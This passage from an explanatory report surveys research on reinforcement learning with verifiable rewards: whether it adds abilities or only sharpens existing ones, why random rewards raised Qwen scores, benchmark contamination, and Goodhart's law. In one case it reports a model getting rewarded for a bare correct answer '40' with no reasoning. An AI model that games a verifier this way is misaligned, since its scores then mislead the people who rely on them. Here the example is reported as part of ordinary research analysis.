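| Mathematics, verifier | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 | 25.5 |
| Chat, reward model | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 | 35.3 |

The results resemble those of Yin and colleagues. Training on mathematics took the AlpacaEval score from 4.5 to 35.4, and training on chat took it to 54.0. The gap in creative writing is under one point, so the model trained on mathematics lags mainly in chat. Since different teams trained the two models with different data and settings, the ten-point gap in the average is only approximate.

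Prompts mattered as well as the reward. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, training on real conversations gave an average chat score of 35.4, while a general training mixture with many mathematics and jailbreak prompts gave 25.5 under the same reward model. Switching to a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, made an even bigger difference, reducing the average from 35.4 to 14.8. A developer who moves beyond verifiable tasks therefore depends heavily on having a good reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained on equal amounts of mathematics and chat, which improved performance on both.

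### Research and persuasion by leading models

Studies of the leading models involve harder open-ended work, and their results are mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents using Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This is consistent with the sceptical view that training on tests improves programming more than scientific judgement. But the study covered only two cases, and the agents may have failed because research is hard for reasons unrelated to the training suite.

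*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Models can evidently become very good at persuasion even though it has no answer key. But the result doesn't show that the skill came from training on mathematics or code. It may have come from pretraining, which includes a vast amount of persuasive writing, or from RLHF, which rewards responses that people like.

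Neither study varied the training tasks, so neither can show how much the choice of verifiable tasks helped or hurt. Persuasion also differs from many open-ended tasks because its outcome can be measured. A developer could count donations and use the total as a reward, even though no one could write down the correct conversation in advance.

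## Does RL with verifiable rewards add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model much more likely to find solutions it could already reach occasionally. Whether it also adds new abilities is disputed. Several studies report problems that a model solves only after training, but they differ on how many there are and what should count as a new ability.

Whether RLVR adds new abilities affects how much harm can come from filtering a task suite for verifiability. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, the model keeps whatever ability pretraining gave it on the kinds of tasks developers leave out. If RLVR builds new skills, the choice of tasks determines which skills the model gains, and it may never learn to do something because no verifier could score it.

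### Measuring ability over many attempts

Most of the debate rests on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts (at least k of them), count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible choices contain none, so the estimate is 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

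Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 50% of attempts and B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

Training nearly doubles the score on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher when both models get four or more attempts. The usual cause, which researchers call diversity collapse, is that the trained model's attempts become more alike, so extra attempts add little.

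GRPO makes this outcome plausible. Most groups of eight rollouts on B will contain no correct answer, so B usually contributes nothing to training. Meanwhile, every update for A changes weights that B also depends on.

### The evidence that RLVR only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossing of the curves in almost all their tests. They compared open models with versions trained by RLVR, giving both the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

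The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues then compared the problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one consecutive set of problems from a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

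They also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where T is the number of tokens in a response and P is the probability the base model gives to each token. A low value means that the base model finds the text easy to predict. The trained model's responses had perplexities like those of the base model's own most typical responses, and Yue and colleagues concluded that these reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

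The perplexity test is the weakest part of their evidence because it used only two problems, with 16 responses per model for each. Perplexity is also an average, so it can miss a single decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token that the base model would choose once in a million attempts, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

A more revealing experiment tracked one 7-billion-parameter model as GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems:

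| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model's single-attempt score on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. Most of the loss in pass@256 came in the last 300 steps, when it fell by 4.4 points. Those steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones.

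The researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind the base model. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight also helped slightly. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, which might be expected to preserve variety, made pass@128 much worse.

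Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference from game-playing programs comes from where training starts. Programs that learned Go from scratch kept discovering strategies. A language model has vastly more possible moves, and it earns rewards only because pretraining has already made sensible text likely. When it strays far from that text, it usually writes nonsense and gets no reward, so training keeps it close to what it already knew.

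Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Because the solutions came from another model, it could learn approaches that it would never have sampled itself. Imitation can therefore expand the range of math problems a model solves, though Huan and colleagues found that it damages other abilities.

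### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. If the base model's successes that come only after many attempts are mostly guesses, they are weak evidence of its ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. Programming results also support their conclusion, since a guess will rarely pass a full set of tests.

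But one of their own examples shows how hard such checks are. The problem describes a town of 900 people, all of whom own candy hearts. Another 195 own diamond rings, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own garden spades, with overlaps. If 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four? The correct calculation is

900 = 2,024 − 905 − 3X,

where 2,024 is the sum of the four groups and 905 is 437 + 2 × 234. This gives X = 73. The base model set up the right equation but wrote 1,924 in place of 2,024 and 805 in place of 905. The two errors cancel, so it also got 73, and Yue and colleagues printed the solution as a correct one.

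Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. An attempt counts only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained on DAPO's 17,000 integer-answer problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers read some of the disputed cases.

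On ordinary pass@k, they found the same crossing as Yue and colleagues. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which the base model couldn't have memorized because it came out after the model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts.

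Training did not improve performance on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and requires free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's narrow set of problems. If they are right, the rule that every answer must be an integer also limited where the new ability appeared.

The judge model may grade a base model's untidy writing more harshly than a trained model's orderly solutions, so the result depends on how well this 8-billion-parameter model distinguishes bad reasoning from bad presentation. Still, the human inspections confirmed that it had found serious errors.

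Wen and colleagues also explain that rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning gets the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10%. If one attempt in five is sound, then 18 of every 26 rewarded attempts are sound, and training will mostly strengthen sound reasoning. If only one attempt in a hundred is sound, then only about one in 12 rewarded attempts is sound. Sound reasoning still gets a higher reward on average, but in a group of eight attempts, a rewarded one will usually have reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. This may be why Chen, He and Zhao's small models failed to learn many hard problems that they occasionally got right.

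### Problems the base model never solved

Benchmarks that base models can nearly finish with enough attempts leave little room for anything new to show. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore built a test from problems that models fail:

1. They started with 53,682 problems from DAPO's suite and another public collection, DeepScaleR. They kept 34,515 with integer answers and no multiple choice, Chinese text or figures.
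2. They removed every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest.
3. They kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini reached the reference answer within two attempts, to make sure the answer was right. After they removed problems that appear in standard benchmarks, 184 remained.
4. They had 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 1,024 times. At least one model failed 181 of them completely, and all 11 base models failed 41.

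The problems aren't especially hard for people. When GPT-5 rated the difficulty of all 41, the median was 4 out of 10 and none scored above 6.5.

For each trained model, the researchers took the problems its base model had never solved and measured the share that the trained model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. They call this share the expansion rate.

| Trained model | Method | Unsolved by its base model | Newly solved | Expansion rate |
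|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

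The two Nemotron models come from Nvidia's *ProRL* (May 2025), which argued that RLVR does expand what a model can solve if it runs for longer and covers a broader range of tasks. On the *MATH-Beyond* problems, it did so only slightly, and the extra training between the two versions added only two solved problems. *MATH-Beyond* tests only mathematics, so it doesn't measure gains on the other kinds of task in Nvidia's broader mixture.

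Skywork's model did best of the four. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that its developers trained it at a higher temperature and took steps to keep its output varied, which gave it more chance to find new approaches. That plausibly explains the result, but the model is also larger than the other three and had a different starting point.

Some of the new solutions may be due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts. Without any training, it then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. Giving the base models a second set of attempts would show how many problems they solve only the second time. The comparison with imitation is also rough, as the researchers say, because the Qwen3 models differ in their base models and training.

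### Gains hidden by larger losses

Pass@256 combines problems gained with problems lost, so it can fall even when a model has learned something new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. During training, they gave it 256 attempts at each test problem.

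Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number that it had solved became unsolvable, and that number kept growing, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Yue and colleagues had treated such a fall as evidence that RL does not add new abilities.

But a single new success is weak evidence of a new ability. If training changed nothing and a model got one correct answer across 256 attempts before training and 256 after, there is a 50% chance that the correct answer came after training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that a problem with no successes before training needs at least five afterward for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. The same threshold applies in reverse to a problem the model appears to have lost the ability to solve.

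They blame the losses on overtraining. For a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times that increase. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the best guess is that p is 1/8. At that rate, the model is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further practice can't improve pass@256. It can only make the model more likely to repeat its favourite solutions.

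The training records fit this account. Groups with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64% of the total. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the average single-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's score on two difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

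This experiment shows that RLVR needn't reduce coverage, but it is less clear that the model gained a new skill. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so the experiment used a method that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1. Training therefore had no correct solutions to reinforce and only made the model less likely to repeat its mistakes. This left more probability for other answers, including correct ones that the model could already produce but rarely did.

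Their full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those with at least four in eight. The table compares it with the base model and with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that doesn't compare rollouts within a group:

| Benchmark | Base: pass@1 | Base: pass@256 | REINFORCE: pass@256 | New method: pass@1 | New method: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 75.6% | 96.6% |
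| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 37.1% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 37.1% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the method kept the base model's coverage but did not extend it. The ten-point gain on the AIME was three problems out of 30, from one training run. Stopping another method after five passes instead of 20 also recovered some of the lost coverage, but slightly lowered the single-attempt score.

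### Chaining simple steps

A model may gain the ability to solve long problems just by getting better at short ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of arithmetic, which are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each element is a move forward or back. FWD(ad) is 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) is 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or BACK(ec).

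The researchers used GRPO to train six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 single operations. They then tested the models on 800 problems that each chained two to five operations and had not appeared in training.

The test uses the fact that the success rates of independent steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time will get five in a row right only 0.24% of the time, but at 70% per step it will get all five right 17% of the time. Better accuracy on individual steps can thus turn a problem that looks impossible into one the model solves regularly.

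A base model failed some chained problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that subset. The product of the accuracies on individual steps predicted accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues regard this as a new ability, even though training may have taught no new knowledge. But rewards started near zero and rose sharply during training, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The chained problems also repeat the operations the model practised. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect better performance on longer tasks of the same kind, but not on tasks that need a step no verifier ever scored.

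Training also made some skills worse. The Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on some single operations they had done well before, while the Qwen models lost little. RLVR maximizes the average reward, which can rise even as performance on some tasks declines. Tasks outside the suite don't count toward the reward at all, so they could get worse too.

### The effect of a problem's difficulty

Examining a model's internal activity might show whether training creates new abilities or only changes how much the model uses the ones it has. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes closest to doing this, although it is mainly about which problems are worth training on. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and tracks those features during training.

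Easy problems strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic computation, and weakened those linked to deliberate reasoning. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened both computation and multi-step reasoning. Hard problems activated reasoning features but helped only when the model happened to find a successful solution.

These results fit the idea that RLVR changes the balance among existing processes. But the researchers used the same autoencoder throughout training, so every change appears as one of its features becoming stronger or weaker. A new process that didn't match any of those features would be hard to detect.

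Their training experiments bear more directly on task selection. Medium problems raised scores most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. Adding harder problems almost always helped, as long as the model solved them at least once in eight attempts. Problems it failed all eight times gave erratic results.

The researchers also trained on single problems, ten at each level of difficulty. Some hard problems improved the model's general score, but many lowered it sharply, sometimes below the starting point. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry question with "40" and no reasoning, and the verifier rewarded it because the answer was correct.

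### Real contradictions and different yardsticks

Part of the disagreement is about how many failures it takes to say that a model lacks an ability. Take Wang and colleagues' example of a model that solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time before training and 17% afterwards. The chance that the base model solves it at least once depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
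|---|---|
| 128 | 27% |
| 256 | 46% |
| 1,024 | 92% |

Both studies could describe this model correctly, because they allow the base model different numbers of attempts. It will probably fail all 128 attempts in a test like Wang and colleagues', so the later success will count as a new ability. But it will almost certainly succeed at least once if it gets 1,024 attempts, as in some of Yue and colleagues' tests, and the same improvement will then count as sharpening.

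Hard problems look useless in one study and essential in another, but the studies used different training methods. In the difficulty study, GRPO could strongly reward a rare lucky answer, like the unexplained "40". Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where every rollout failed, so their method could never reinforce a lucky answer. They were also trying to raise pass@256, whereas the difficulty study mainly measured single-attempt accuracy.

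The results on programming are harder to reconcile. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook trained ones given enough attempts, including on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Wen and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions, as did Skywork's model on the version they tested. Code tests are hard to pass by guessing, so correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can't explain the difference. The studies used different trained models, and a better training recipe may be the reason. If so, loss of coverage is common with RLVR but avoidable.

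No study covered here shows that RLVR gave a model a large set of abilities that its base model completely lacked. The clearest gains are in contest programming, tasks that combine steps the model has already practised, and a minority of the hardest mathematics problems. Some of the apparent sharpening may not reflect better reasoning, since random rewards can raise some models' scores and benchmark problems may have been in the base models' pretraining data.

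### Small models and checkable tasks

The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Many of the training runs were also short. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps and Chen, Zheng and colleagues 140, compared with 10,400 in DeepSeek's main experiment. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that much larger training runs, or tasks in which an agent gets feedback over many turns, might produce new abilities. Leading developers now use both, but outsiders can't compare the models from before and after training without access to them.

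Nearly all the evidence also comes from tasks with a verifier, because pass@k depends on one. Measuring pass@256 on a benchmark of 500 problems means marking 128,000 attempts. People couldn't mark that many essays or pieces of medical advice, and a model judge's errors would add up. So nobody knows how much unused ability a base model has on the tasks developers leave out, or whether training on mathematics and code reduces it.

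Even if RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, leaving a task out of training still makes the model less useful for it. A programmer can generate 256 solutions and use tests to pick one that works. Someone who asks for advice gets one answer, or a few, and usually can't tell which is best, so good advice that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to them. All these studies agree that RLVR is good at making such rare successes common.

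## Why did random rewards raise scores, and what does that show?

Random rewards raised some models' scores mainly because training made the models rely more on habits and knowledge they already had, though researchers disagree about how. This matters because a higher score on a checkable benchmark is the usual evidence that RLVR has taught a model something, yet in these experiments scores rose even though the rewards did not depend on whether answers were correct.

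### The experiment

Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, changing only the reward between runs. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the reference | 29.1 |
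| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers therefore raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The advantage was clearer on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models. On that test, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

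Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers.

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers still reinforces mostly sound reasoning, because many wrong answers are close to the right ones. Random rewards are harder to explain, because they don't favor correct answers on average, even when the model is usually right. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, so if most of the rewarded rollouts are correct, most of the penalized ones are too, and the two effects cancel out on average.

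### Reasoning in code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted that it would print 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. It got 60.9% of problems right when it used code and 28% when it didn't.

Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, that change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the 21.4-point gain. The estimate is rough because the problems the model first solved in words may differ from the others.

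Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen. The wrong-answer reward still worked on MATH-500 under that restriction, so code wasn't the only useful habit.

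With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of answers with code rose at first, then fell as the model became more accurate when reasoning in words. This suggests the model learned something from these rewards besides using code more often.

### Does clipping strengthen old habits?

These results don't explain why random rewards should favour code. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far the model can move in one round of updates. For each token, GRPO maximizes

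min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the rollout's advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is typically 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer affects it, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse is true.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this could favour tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates rarely take it past either. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect it, and that limit pushes the probability back up. Over many random updates, likely tokens should therefore become more likely.

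When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though results varied with the random seed and some runs did improve. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment several times in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping, which affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. That doesn't rule out clipping as a cause, because random updates cancel out over many steps while a small, consistent bias builds up. Their repeated runs are stronger evidence, showing that a model can improve without clipping. They found that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but scores rose in some runs where variety fell and in others where it grew.

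### Recall of the test problems

The model may also have seen the test problems during pretraining, which researchers call contamination. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the first part of each problem. From the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%:

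| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. This is strong evidence that it had seen much of the benchmark, because a problem can't be solved reliably when its ending is missing.

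To test whether random rewards work without recall, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. One has the answer 8586.00036544592. Models almost never match such an answer exactly, so the researchers gave partial credit for being close:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (They add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 8586 would earn nearly full credit.

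Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady gains, and the trained model's average reward rose above the original model's best in 16 attempts, a result that is also relevant to the pass@k debate. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

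Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards worked on MATH-500. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the new problems they tested were long decimal arithmetic rather than competition mathematics. A habit that helps a model with one may not help with the other.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs that it was recalling memorized answers. As training with wrong-answer rewards continued, Qwen got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text, including the problems. Llama got worse at both. The researchers traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen's network. Restoring part of those layers to their original weights lowered accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that the researchers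 classified as leaked, but had no effect on LiveMathBench accuracy.

Their way of identifying leaked questions is weak. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the original model still scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions used in that test, so many of its earlier failures were probably bad luck in sampling. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores had risen sharply, although Qwen could complete almost none of its problems in Wu and colleagues' test.

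A later test in the same paper gives a better sense of how much recall contributed. Yan and colleagues built a detector for remembered answers and weakened the relevant neurons only when it fired. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had begun to answer correctly, it got 19 (about 15%) wrong again. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Recall therefore seems to account for some of the gains, but most of them remained after this intervention.

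### Gains that a better prompt could produce

Some of the apparent improvement came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the questions were in the official chat template, the standard format for conversations. Much of the gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already get without the template.

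In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize this and other reinforcement-learning studies for understating the original model's ability. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which is easy to try.

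### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. If n of G rollouts are correct, they calculate that coin-toss rewards remove an average of

n(G − n)/G

from the advantage that correct rollouts should receive together (before dividing by the standard deviation). With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are.

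This helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise. The same expression, n(G − n)/G, gives the total advantage that correct rollouts would receive under accurate grading. Random rewards therefore remove the entire signal on average, and a strong model loses less only because accurate grading would have given it a smaller signal.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, but then training became unstable and its score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. When Chen and colleagues used harder training problems from past AIMEs, that model and the larger QwQ-32B improved, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. The effect isn't limited to one model family. But the researchers say that both the Llama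 model's base and DeepSeek-R1 showed contamination on MATH-500, so its gain there could have come from recalling memorized answers.

### Random rewards as a test of what a model can learn

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), random rewards also worked on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from pretraining and from mid-training, the next stage, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

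They compared a version from the end of pretraining, which solved 2.5% of the problems, with one from early in mid-training, which solved 13.5%. Both versions trained on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards. On the earlier version's rollouts, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later version's rollouts, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The same answers were rewarded for both versions, so the number of wrong answers rewarded can't explain the difference.

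In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but replaced the problem with random tokens. In the best of 32 runs, random rewards raised a mid-training version's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens and random rewards. It more likely became better at answering in a way that let it use arithmetic it had already learned. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be this superficial.

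One proposal is to use random rewards to measure what further training can bring out of a model. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped OLMo-2. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points.

The runs behind that last average varied widely: four of the eight reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three. A single run is therefore a poor test of whether random rewards help. This variation may also partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for OLMo, though they used different problems.

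### Separating learning from recall and better use of old skills

Choosing tasks because they have answer keys makes these mistakes more likely. Problems with published answers are the easiest to check and the most likely to have appeared in the model's pretraining data. A difficulty filter doesn't remove these problems, because a 50% pass rate doesn't show whether the model works out the answer or sometimes remembers it.

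The problem also affects how to interpret other RLVR experiments, many of which use Qwen models and MATH-500. Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3 family too. If training mostly brought out existing ability, that would also explain why training Yin's Qwen3 model on chat prompts improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics problems. Comparing methods on the same starting model is safer than relying on raw gains, because every version starts with the same memorized material.

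A study that claims RLVR taught a model something needs several controls:

- A matching run with random rewards, repeated with different seeds. The extra gain from correct rewards is better evidence of learning than the total gain. In the original experiment, that means 7.7 points instead of 29.1.
- Test problems written or generated after the model's training data ended. These prevent recall of the answers, but the OLMo results show that scores on new problems can still rise without correct rewards.
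- Models from several families, at more than one level of ability. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. A researcher who tested only Qwen might conclude that accurate rewards hardly matter.
- The original model's best score with a good prompt and a few worked examples. Without it, a study may credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that a user could get by wording the question differently.

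## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Verifiability bias is partly a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. The law applies when developers train a model hard on a verifier's score or treat success on the training suite as a sign of general usefulness. It doesn't apply when they simply leave a task out. A skill that nobody trains or measures may stay as it was, whereas heavy training on a flawed measure can worsen what the measure was meant to track.

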